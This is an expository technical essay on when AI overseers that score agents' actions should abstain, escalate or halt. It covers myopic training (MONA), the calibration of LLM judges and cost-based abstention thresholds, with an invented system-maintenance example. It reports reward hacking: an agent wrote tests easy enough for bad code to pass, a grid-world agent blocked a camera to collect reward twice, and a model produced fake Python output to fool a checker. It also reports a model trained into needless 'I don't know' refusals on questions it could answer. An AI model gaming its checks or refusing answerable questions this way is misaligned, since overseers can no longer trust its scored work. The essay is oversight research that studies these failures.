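# Abstention and escalation by AI overseers that cannot judge an action's consequences

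## What an overseer can do when it cannot judge an action

In reinforcement learning, an AI system that acts step by step in an environment (an agent) tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, for each one. The training algorithm then makes highly rewarded actions more likely. In chess, the rules determine the reward. Most of the work that companies want from agents has no such rules, so developers have an overseer, either a person or another AI model, assign the reward. The overseer will eventually face an action whose consequences it cannot predict. It can guess a score, abstain by giving no score, or escalate by passing the unscored action to a reviewer who should judge it better. A policy for abstention and escalation specifies when the overseer does each of these, what reward the agent receives in the meantime, and who reviews the escalated actions.

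Take, as an invented example, an agent that maintains a company's computer systems. It restarts services, installs updates and deletes old files. The value of such actions lies mostly in the future: deleting a folder frees space today, and whether that was wise comes out on the day somebody needs the folder. Ordinary reinforcement learning copes with this by adding up. It credits an action with its own reward and with all the rewards that follow,

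r(now) + γ · r(next step) + γ² · r(the step after) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent then learns whatever leads to a high total, including plans that no human understands and plans that corrupt the scoring itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. In one of their experiments an agent wrote tests for a program and afterwards the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning it learned to write tests so easy that bad code passed them.

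Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), cuts the sum off after its first term and puts a forecast in place of the rest. In state s the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the action's immediate reward and rᴬ is the foresight reward. To set rᴬ, the overseer estimates how much the action improves future prospects, before anyone has seen the outcome. The method is myopic because no reward from a later step enters, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that would earn reward later. The overseer must judge the plan rather than its results, since hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues derived rᴬ from the outcomes of completed episodes.

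Under MONA, all the agent's trained foresight comes from the overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA reaches an optimal policy if these forecasts equal the true value of continuing optimally, and does at least as well as an expert if they equal the value of letting that expert continue. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice, the published runs of ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% hacking. MONA with an exact foresight reward ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behavior. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) instead used an overseer that had to learn its forecasts from examples. The agent still did not hack, but even in the best run it showed the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the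 original, so undertraining may explain much of the gap.

### What a forced score does

Training algorithms rarely use a raw score. They subtract a baseline from it, and the sign of the difference, the advantage, decides whether the action becomes more or less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the agent makes several attempts at the same task and their average serves as the baseline:

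advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the maintenance agent proposes four ways of freeing disk space (the numbers are again invented). Three are sound, and the overseer scores them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The fourth deletes a kind of folder the overseer has never seen. It should score 0.1, because the folder holds the only backups of last year's accounts, but the overseer guesses 0.9. The group average is then 0.625. The deletion is 0.275 above the average, so training makes it more likely. All three sound proposals, including the best, are below the average and become less likely. With the right score, the average would have been 0.425, and training would have made the deletion less likely and the sound proposals more likely. The opposite error is also possible. If the deletion should score 0.9 but gets 0.1, training makes it less likely even though it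 is the best of the four proposals.

Such errors largely average out over many actions if they are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty scoring in the training of language models. If a checker accepts bad answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects good ones at a rate ρ⁻, and nothing else about the answer affects these rates, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The signal keeps its direction as long as this factor is above zero. In one of the studies, the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a factor of 0.2. The open model Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed at 30%.

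An overseer that cannot judge an action still bases its decision on something, perhaps a familiar-looking command or a confident explanation, and the agent can learn to produce whatever that is. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on long decimal sums with a deliberately flawed checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. Training could collapse even when wrong acceptances were very rare at the start, so the initial error rate was a poor warning. Decimal sums are very different from system maintenance, so the percentages will not carry over, but the mechanism should.

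In the same experiments, scores that were too low did less harm. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the model switched to another format and caught up. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports a case where rejecting right answers did much more harm. Small models were trained to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another model as the judge. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was tested on former-state capitals that it had known but had not been trained on, and it refused to name 98% of them. When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly. The judge put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic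 at 0.96, but it accepted only answers above 0.98 and had no option besides accepting and rejecting.

The two results probably differ because the set-ups left the model different alternatives. A model that loses credit for one format can write the same sum in another. A question about a capital has only one correct answer, and "I don't know" earned a safe half point. For an agent, this suggests that an undeserved low score does little harm when several good actions lead to the same end, but a great deal when the rejected action was the only good one.

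Move 37 was one of those rarer actions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played it in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took it for a blunder and saw its brilliance only after the game. AlphaGo could learn such moves because it trained on winning, and the rules of Go define winning exactly. Under MONA, an overseer would have had to approve of the move beforehand, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method would find it with difficulty, if at all. They accept that avoiding harmful plans this way also means forgoing brilliant plans that nobody understands. Abstention reduces this loss only a little. An overseer that withholds its score does not train the agent out of the move, but nothing reinforces the move until someone can judge it. An overseer that mistakes the move for a blunder will not abstain at all.

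### Why the overseer cannot tell

An overseer may be unable to judge an action because it lacks knowledge that others have. For example, the maintenance agent might propose a repair command for a storage system that the overseer has never come across, though any specialist would know what the command does. The overseer may also lack evidence, as when the agent wants to shut down an old database and the log doesn't show whether another department still uses it. In other cases, nobody can foresee the result. If a disk has started to report errors and the agent proposes to replace it at the weekend, no expert can say whether it will last until then.

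Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, so more knowledge or a better judge could reduce it. They call it aleatoric when it comes from chance and remains however good the judge is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles the second. They add that somebody who must decide right away can ignore the distinction. It matters to somebody who can refuse or postpone the decision, such as an overseer that may abstain.

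The unfamiliar repair command is an epistemic problem and the failing disk is an aleatoric one. The old database is harder to classify, because the log alone cannot settle the question but one more fact would. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same observation about data in which two classes overlap until a second measurement separates them. Whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what information one may add. The distinction is even less clear for agents built on large language models. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, attribute part of an agent's uncertainty to noisy tools and changing environments, and argue that introspection on the model cannot estimate that part. The position paper *Position* (2025) goes further and calls the dichotomy unhelpful for developing such agents. It is still useful to an overseer, which needs to know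 whether anyone else would judge the action better.

A stronger reviewer can make up for an overseer's unfamiliarity with an action if the reviewer has the relevant experience. If the overseer lacks evidence, a stronger reviewer helps only if it can get that evidence. A larger model that reads the same log is still missing the evidence, while an ordinary engineer can call the department that has it. Farquhar and colleagues allow for this kind of help. Their list of ways to produce a foresight reward includes a prediction market and a commissioned research team, but they warn that the overseer must then worry about the helper's motives.

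Abstaining is often a mistake here, even though no reviewer can know whether the disk will fail. A foresight reward is an expected value, which an overseer can state without knowing the outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the case of a weather forecaster who may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% and be very unsure of the figure for lack of data. If the company's records show how often disks with such errors fail within a week, the overseer is like the forecaster who is certain of the odds. It can weigh the risk against the cost of an immediate replacement and give a good score, even if the disk then fails. The overseer should abstain when it is unsure of the odds themselves. Escalation makes sense if better data or a better judge could make the odds more certain. Otherwise it only causes delay, and the overseer has to choose between leaving the action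 unscored for good and stopping the agent.

### Withholding, halting and escalating

Withholding means giving the action no score, so that training neither strengthens nor weakens it on this occasion. A score of zero could do either, because the algorithm compares it with the baseline like any other score. Withholding does not determine whether the action goes ahead. Halting means ending the episode, so that the agent takes no further steps from the point the overseer could not judge. This matters when the unjudged action would lead to a situation where the overseer would be no better able to judge the actions that follow. Escalating means sending the case on in the hope of getting a later, more trustworthy score. An overseer can combine all three by withholding its own score, escalating the case, and halting the agent while the case is open.

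An overseer's options all differ from an agent's own "I don't know", which has its own literature. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes a training method in which a model earns +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which exceeds zero only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if λ = 1, and when it is more than about 91% sure if λ = 10. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model can stop mid-reasoning for a fixed reward, and a fallback takes over. In both designs the agent itself chooses to abstain, and it can learn to weigh the reward for abstaining against the expected reward for continuing.

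An overseer's abstention reflects a different kind of ignorance from an agent's. The agent may have good reason to be confident in an action that the overseer cannot judge, as with Move 37, and an incompetent agent may sound sure of itself. An overseer also cannot count on the agent to volunteer its doubts. When Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models of the time about heavy penalties for wrong answers, the models typically abstained in less than 1% of cases and still got more than 10% wrong. Training with the three-way reward changed that on logic puzzles, where a small model's error rate fell from 15% to below 2% with λ = 1. But this training teaches a model to recognize when its own answer is doubtful, which does not help an overseer foresee the answer's consequences.

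### The maintenance agent in numbers

All figures for the maintenance company are invented. The agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, and the overseer's foresight rewards are reliable for 9,200 of them. The overseer abstains on the other 800 and escalates them to a stronger model, which costs $0.05 a case, or $40 a day. The stronger model settles 640 cases, and the remaining 160 go to five engineers. Each of these takes 15 minutes and costs $20, for a daily total of $3,200 and 40 hours, which fills an eight-hour day for all five engineers. Without the stronger model, all 800 cases would go to engineers and take 200 hours, a full day for 25 people.

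These calculations generously assume that the overseer identifies exactly the 800 actions on which it is unreliable. A real overseer would score some of those actions with misplaced confidence and abstain on other actions that it could have judged well.

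## Detecting that a score would be unreliable

To abstain on the right actions, an overseer needs a confidence estimate for each score that is available before the outcome and is lower when the score is likely to be wrong. Most research on such estimates concerns language models that judge text, for instance by choosing the better of two answers, because researchers can compare those judgments with human labels. Judging text is easier than predicting the consequences of a deletion, so an overseer of agents would probably get worse results than these judges do.

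### Calibration error and AUROC

A confidence is calibrated if one can take it at face value, so that 80% of the judgments with a confidence of 80% turn out right. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the judgments into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of judgments in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

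If half the judgments have a confidence of 0.9 but only 70% are right, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong judgments tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

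A signal can do well on one measure and fail on the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a judge that always reports its overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero but does not separate right scores from wrong ones. In the invented maintenance company, the overseer is reliable on 9,200 of 10,000 actions. If it attached a confidence of 92% to every score, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell which 800 scores to withhold. Conversely, a signal that reads 0.99 for every right score and 0.98 for every wrong one is badly calibrated but separates them perfectly. An overseer that abstains below a threshold only needs the signal to rank right scores above wrong ones, so AUROC is more useful here than calibration error. It is also harder to improve, because rescaling the confidence values can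 fix calibration but cannot improve the ranking.

### The judge's probability and its stated confidence

A language model picks each piece of text (a token) from a probability distribution. If a judge must answer A or B, a developer can read off the model's raw outputs for the two letters, l(A) and l(B), and turn them into probabilities:

p(A) = e^l(A) / (e^l(A) + e^l(B)), and likewise for B.

The larger of the two is the confidence. It costs no extra computation, but many commercial models do not disclose it.

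How well an answer's probability predicts whether the answer is correct depends heavily on the task and the format. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had nine models decide whether content broke moderation rules, answering with a single digit and no reasoning. The AUROC of the answer's probability ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 on text, for the seven models they could test on it, and from 0.62 to 0.85 on videos, for all nine. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) got much worse results from judges that write a structured report. The probabilities clustered above 0.999, and the AUROC on three Qwen3.5 models was between 0.32 and 0.49, which means wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than correct ones.

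The likely reason is that a judge's reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge states it, so the probability of the final token mostly reflects whether the verdict fits the preceding text. Bachar and colleagues also found that asking for reasoning first inflated confidence and harmed calibration. An overseer that has to think through an action's consequences will reason at length, so its token probabilities are probably a poor guide. Qi and colleagues instead use the reasoning itself, splitting an evaluation into sub-checks and measuring, among other things, whether the steps support the verdict and whether the claims rest on evidence. In their own tests, this gave an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.80 on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.56 to 0.70 on the Qwen models.

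A developer can also ask the judge to state a probability as a percentage, which works with any model. This stated probability can differ from the token probability, and a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). On 490 pairs of answers, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. The stated probabilities were still unreliable in the middle of the range. When the judge gave answer A a 60% to 80% chance of being better, A was better only 46% of the time.

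Judges are mostly overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence ranged from 12% for Qwen3-235B to 74% for Mistral-Nemo, with GPT-4o at 39%. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen more recent models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two beat the human tester on the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), but several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better.

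*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well systems' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on realistic work. It gave sixteen systems 750 audits of patient records, asking for instance whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The AUROC of stated confidence, measured on half of the cases, ranged from 0.563 for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 0.711 for Qwen-3.7-Plus, and a system's AUROC was almost unrelated to its accuracy. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, which leaves few possible thresholds.

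These differences affect how much human review is needed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of the audits. But to reach a target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time. The systems in this study rated their own audits, whereas an overseer rates its score for someone else's action, but auditing a record is close to what an overseer does when it reads a log.

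Some developers estimate a judge's confidence with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations to predict whether its verdict is right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), probes were better calibrated than stated confidence on JudgeBench but worse on RewardBench, another set of answer pairs. The paper attributes the RewardBench result to judges getting most of that set right, which makes their overconfidence look like good calibration. The maintenance overseer could look well calibrated for the same reason. If it claimed 95% confidence in every score and was right on 92%, its calibration error would be only 3 percentage points.

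### Disagreement and simulated annotators

One can estimate a judge's confidence by asking it the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree, instead of asking how sure it is. Tian and colleagues asked the same model each question ten times with some randomness, took the majority verdict, and used the share of answers that matched it as the confidence score. For GPT-4o, this raised the calibration error from 39% to 47%. The method can fail because it assigns 100% confidence to a mistake that the model makes all ten times.

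Several different models are less likely to share a mistake, though they still can because they have learned from much the same text. If the overseers give numerical scores, their disagreement can be measured by the spread of those scores, such as their standard deviation. Tian and colleagues give the verdicts and written critiques of several judges to another model, which decides by weighing the arguments rather than only counting votes. They report better calibration with this method.

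Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, create disagreement within a single model by having it imitate different people. They take, say, five human annotators and five examples of each one's past preferences. The judge sees the new case five times, each time after the examples of a different annotator, and the confidence in its verdict is the highest average probability:

confidence = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | the case, examples from annotator j).

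If the simulated annotators disagree, no verdict gets a high average. The table shows results for GPT-4-turbo, the study's strongest judge, on chat answers (AlpacaEval) and summaries (TL;DR).

| Signal, from Jung and colleagues | AlpacaEval: ECE | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: ECE | TL;DR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
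| Same method, random labels on the examples | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

GPT-4-turbo is long out of date, so the absolute numbers are no longer relevant, but the third row is still useful. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' preferences with coin tosses, the calibration error on AlpacaEval still fell from 0.217 to 0.113, which is most of the improvement they got with real preferences. Much of the benefit seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging, and less from imitating real people. On the summaries, however, random labels barely changed the AUROC, and only real preferences raised it.

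The maintenance company could use its five engineers' past verdicts as examples. Low confidence would then flag actions the engineers would probably disagree about, but not an action on which all five would make the same mistake, because the method predicts agreement with people, not what happens to the folder. The guarantee that Jung and colleagues derive from this signal also concerns agreement with people.

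### Single scores, comparisons and distance from the training data

Many overseers are reward models, which developers train on human preferences to output a score directly, without written reasoning. One might expect disagreement among several of them to reveal uncertainty. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, explain why it often doesn't. The usual training method assumes that the probability of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

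P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Suppose one reward model scores two proposals 0.9 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.4 and 0.3. The models differ by half a point on each proposal, but they predict exactly the same preferences. Adding a constant to all the scores for a given prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so even unlimited training data could not determine which model is right. Uncertainty about a single score is therefore ill-defined, because the score has no correct value. A large spread between models may reflect real uncertainty or only a different zero point.

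A model that compares two answers estimates the difference r₁ − r₂, so any constant added to both scores cancels. The data determine that difference wherever they cover it, so it makes sense to ask how uncertain the estimate is. Training loses little when differences replace scores, because an action's advantage can be calculated as the average of its differences from the other proposals in the group. But the overseer loses an absolute standard, so it can rank four ways to free disk space without determining whether any of them is safe.

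Xu and colleagues note an exception. If people have rated individual answers on a meaningful scale, the model has a definite quantity to predict and its uncertainty is well-defined. Such ratings are scarcer than comparisons. A foresight reward can meet this condition if its scale has a fixed meaning, such as the probability that nobody will need the folder within a year.

Xu and colleagues measure how uncertain a comparison is with a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), an output layer that tracks how far an input is from the training data. The method needs only one model and one pass per pair, and it has four steps.

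1. The model reads the prompt and both answers and produces a list of numbers, h, that represents them. Spectral normalization limits how far the model's layers can stretch distances, which helps to keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones.
2. A fixed random transformation turns h into features φ. A weighted sum of these gives the raw preference g, which is positive if the first answer looks better.
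3. After training, one more pass over the data builds a matrix C from C⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ. Here φᵢ are the features of training pair i, qᵢ is its predicted preference probability, I is the identity matrix and τ a constant. Each pair makes C smaller in the direction of its own features.
4. For a new pair the layer computes u = √(1 + λφᵀCφ), with λ a scaling factor, and outputs g/u.

Near the training data, u is close to 1 and g passes through almost unchanged. Farther away, u grows and pulls the prediction towards 50:50. If g is 2, for example, the preference probability is 88% at u = 1 but only 62% at u = 4.

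The two numbers separate the kinds of uncertainty that matter for escalation. A g near zero with a low u means that the pair is familiar but people would be split on it. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and a stronger judge will not help much. A high u means that the model has seen little like the pair, so the uncertainty is epistemic. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, two test sets unlike the training data, u was higher than on familiar data, and accuracy fell as u rose. Xu and colleagues therefore use u alone to decide which pairs go to a stronger judge.

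The method requires a developer to train the overseer, or at least its last layers, so it does not suit a commercial model available only through an interface. It also measures how unusual a case looks, and a routine command that deletes the only copy of last year's accounts can look ordinary.

### When the verdict is "cannot tell"

An overseer can also be allowed to answer "cannot tell". The audits by Chatrath and colleagues allowed four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, and indeterminate because of medical ambiguity. Across the sixteen systems, indeterminate verdicts were correct 49.3% of the time and definite ones 75.7%, so an indeterminate verdict is a useful warning. It also adds to stated confidence, which still separated right from wrong somewhat within each of the four verdicts (AUROC 0.61 to 0.67).

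"Indeterminate" is a finding about the case, not yet a decision to escalate it. The finding can be correct, as it was for 150 of the 750 audits. If a record really lacks the blood test that would settle the question, a clinician with the same record can only repeat the finding. Whether to escalate depends on how likely the verdict is to be wrong and whether the next reviewer could do better. The same two considerations apply to the old database whose users the log doesn't show.

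Chatrath and colleagues expected that sending every indeterminate verdict to review would waste effort, but report that it did not. Averaged over all systems and reliability targets, this rule sent 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for a rule based on confidence alone. They still prefer to keep indeterminacy separate from low confidence, because the rule worked only because indeterminate verdicts happened to be unreliable in these records, and it would not show if that changed. An overseer that uses both signals should do better than one that uses only one of them.

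A verdict of "cannot tell" is more useful if it comes with a reason. In the moderation study by Bachar and colleagues, the model could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Cases with missing evidence, such as an absent transcript, go to a senior reviewer. An inconclusive definition means that the written policy does not cover the case, and leads to a change in the policy or to retraining. Bachar and colleagues call the uncertainty from missing evidence aleatoric and the uncertainty from an inconclusive definition epistemic. "Aleatoric" is a doubtful label, because it implies that more information would not help, and one can often fetch a missing transcript. The distinction is still useful in practice because the two kinds of case need different people to resolve them.

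Bachar and colleagues feed these reasons, the stated confidence and the token probabilities into a small regression model that predicts whether the verdict is right. On text, this raised the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini from 0.84 to 0.93. On videos, it helped some models and hurt others; the AUROC for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Combining signals is usually worth trying, but it requires hundreds or thousands of cases with known answers, and a combination fitted to one kind of case may fail on another.

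### Confidence in a forecast

The closest studied analogue of a foresight reward is the score from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution before the solution is finished. The score can be read as the probability that continuing from that step will lead to a correct answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested these forecasts on mathematics problems. They stopped a language model partway through a solution, had it finish many times from the same point, and compared the share of correct answers with the score. The scores were too high, especially for weaker language models and for problems harder than those the reward model was trained on.

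Part of the reason is that success depends on who continues the work. A strong model may be almost certain to complete a half-finished proof that a weak model has little chance of completing, and the scorer isn't told which model will continue. A maintenance overseer has the same problem. Taking a database offline for an upgrade is a good first step only if the agent can then carry out the upgrade. The agent's ability changes as training goes on, so a calibration measured last month may not apply to the current agent.

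Park and colleagues found that simple rescaling was not enough. They retrained the output layer to predict quantiles, for instance values that the true success rate should exceed in 90%, 50% and 10% of cases. For a quantile β, the training penalty is

β · max(0, true rate − forecast) + (1 − β) · max(0, forecast − true rate).

With β = 0.1, the penalty for forecasting too high is nine times the penalty for forecasting too low by the same amount, so training pushes the forecast down to a conservative lower bound. In the experiments, this reduced the calibration error to a small value.

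For abstention, the gap between the quantiles is as interesting as the correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restarting a service and running an unfamiliar repair command both have a median forecast of 0.6. The 10% and 90% quantiles are 0.55 and 0.65 for the restart, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the repair command. The overseer can score the restart because its odds are known, but it should abstain on the repair command.

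The approach depends on replaying the same situation many times, which is easy in mathematics. Even there, estimating a true success rate of 0.7 from 20 continuations gives a standard error of about 0.1. A company can delete the backups of last year's accounts only once. It then sees a single outcome, perhaps a year later, which cannot show whether a forecast of 0.7 was right. Checking an answer is easier because the answer is already right or wrong, regardless of who continues the work, and can be compared with a reference solution.

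A foresight reward is even harder to verify because it estimates how much an action improves the outcome. Testing that estimate requires knowing what would have happened without the action, which logs don't record. Simulations and groups of past cases can be used to estimate this, to the extent that they resemble the current case.

Using outcomes for calibration also carries a risk. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, reward hacking returned when foresight rewards were based on outcomes. A developer who recalibrates the overseer on the agent's own results, and then trains the agent on the recalibrated scores, may bring back some of the incentive to hack the reward. Outcomes from other agents, or from before training began, would be safer.

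### Confident and wrong

Some errors trigger none of these signals. In the audits by Chatrath and colleagues, systems were right 85.6% of the time when their verdict was "yes" but 33.6% of the time when it was "medically ambiguous". Their average stated confidence was only 9.7 percentage points lower for "medically ambiguous" verdicts, at 79.7% compared with 89.4%.

Suppose the folder of backups from the earlier example is named "old_logs", and the overseer has seen thousands of deletions of old logs. Its token probability and stated confidence are high. Other models read the same name and agree, as do the simulated engineers. The pair of proposals is close to the training data, and "cannot tell" never comes up. None of these signals would reveal the mistake, because they all depend on the overseer, similar models or the text those models are given, none of which contains the fact that makes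 the deletion a mistake.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the maintenance overseer still abstains on 800 actions a day, but only 480 of these are among the 800 it cannot judge. It abstains needlessly on the other 320, and its unreliable scores for the 320 actions it should have abstained on go into training. Coverage is still 92%, and the selective risk is 320 / 9,200, or about 3.5%.

Training can make the overseer's confident errors more common, even if the overseer itself does not change. When it abstains, the action receives no reinforcement, so the agent learns only from the scores that pass the filter. If some of those scores are too high, the agent takes more of the actions that earn them. Abstaining less often, or slightly more often, does not catch an error the overseer makes with 95% confidence. Catching it requires someone to audit scores the overseer was confident in.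 In this case, an engineer would have to open the "old_logs" folder before the agent deletes it.

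## Setting the threshold for abstaining

A confidence signal ranks an overseer's scores from most to least reliable, but it does not determine how confident the overseer must be to give a score. Whether a 93% chance of being right is enough depends on how much harm would come from a wrong score and how much from no score.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right score costs nothing, a wrong score costs L, and an abstention costs c, which covers the reviewer's time, the delay and the lost training signal. If a score has probability e of being wrong, giving it costs e × L on average. Abstaining costs c in every case. The overseer should therefore abstain when

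e × L > c, or equivalently e > c / L.

With L = 10 and c = 1, the overseer abstains when the chance of error is above 10%. At 7%, scoring has an expected loss of 0.7, which is less than the loss of 1 from abstaining. At 30%, the expected loss from scoring rises to 3, so abstaining is better. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on automatic character recognition in the 1950s.

The overseer doesn't need to know e exactly, only which side of the threshold it falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the overseer must be 80% sure, it doesn't matter whether it is 88% or 96% sure. Even this is hard to establish. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based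 Rejection* (2023) adds that these are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks. Because judges are mostly overconfident, a developer should check past cases to find which reported confidence corresponds to a 10% chance of error.

A foresight reward is a number, so a developer also has to define when it is wrong. One simple choice is to count a score as wrong if it puts the action on the wrong side of the group average, because that reverses the direction of training. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, which compares the expected loss in a given case with the loss assigned to abstaining. With this rule, a developer can count large errors as worse than small ones.

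The loss should measure how far the overseer's forecast is from the best available forecast, not from what later happened. If a disk has a 50% chance of failing by the weekend, a perfect forecast of 0.5 still has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the disk fails. An overseer whose loss includes that error might abstain for no benefit.

### When overrating costs more than underrating

Overrating an irreversible action usually costs more than underrating a useful one. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful. A high score costs q × L(over) on average, where L(over) is the cost of rewarding a harmful action. A low score costs (1 − q) × L(under), where L(under) is the cost of discouraging a good one. Comparing both with c gives two thresholds:

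- give a high score if q < c / L(over);
- give a low score if q > 1 − c / L(under);
- abstain in between.

If both errors have a loss of 10 and abstaining has a loss of 1, the thresholds are a 10% and a 90% risk of harm. For deleting folders, the maintenance company might set L(over) at 50 and L(under) at 5 (these values are invented, like all the company's figures). The overseer then gives a high score only if the risk is below 2%, and a low score only if it is above 80%. It abstains on a deletion with a 5% risk, which would have received a high score under the first thresholds. Restarting a service is easy to undo, so L(over) might also be 5, and the overseer can give a high score up to a risk of 20%. The loss from abstaining can also vary from case to case, and would be higher for an urgent repair.

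There is some evidence that overrating does more harm in training than underrating, even when nothing irreversible happens. Gupta and Joshi describe a code generation experiment with two mixtures of random errors that should have slowed learning equally. The model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were undeserved rejections and 14.6 when most were undeserved acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. The difference is small and can reverse. L(under) should be higher when an action has no good substitute, as with the former capitals in Yue and Vance's experiment.

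Companies rarely know these costs in dollars, but the rule depends only on their ratios. A company can set the threshold by deciding how many abstentions it would accept to prevent one bad score. If it would accept ten, the threshold is 10%.

### Coverage and selective risk

A stricter threshold lowers selective risk but also coverage, as the table shows for the company's 10,000 daily actions. The overseer abstains first on the actions it is least confident about. The last column totals the penalties, at 10 per wrong score and 1 per abstention.

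| Abstentions | Coverage | Wrong scores left | Selective risk | Error rate in the group just removed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 800 | 8.0% | – | 8,000 |
| 400 | 96% | 500 | 5.2% | 75% | 5,400 |
| 800 | 92% | 320 | 3.5% | 45% | 4,000 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 140 | 1.75% | 15% | 3,400 |
| 4,000 | 60% | 60 | 1.0% | 4% | 4,600 |

The first 400 abstentions prevent 300 wrong scores, while the last 2,000 prevent only 80. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes a formula that Chow used in 1970 to explain this pattern. The formula derives the error rate from how abstentions increase as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold slightly from 10% adds abstentions only on actions with about a 10% chance of error, so ten more abstentions prevent one error, compared with fifty at 2%.

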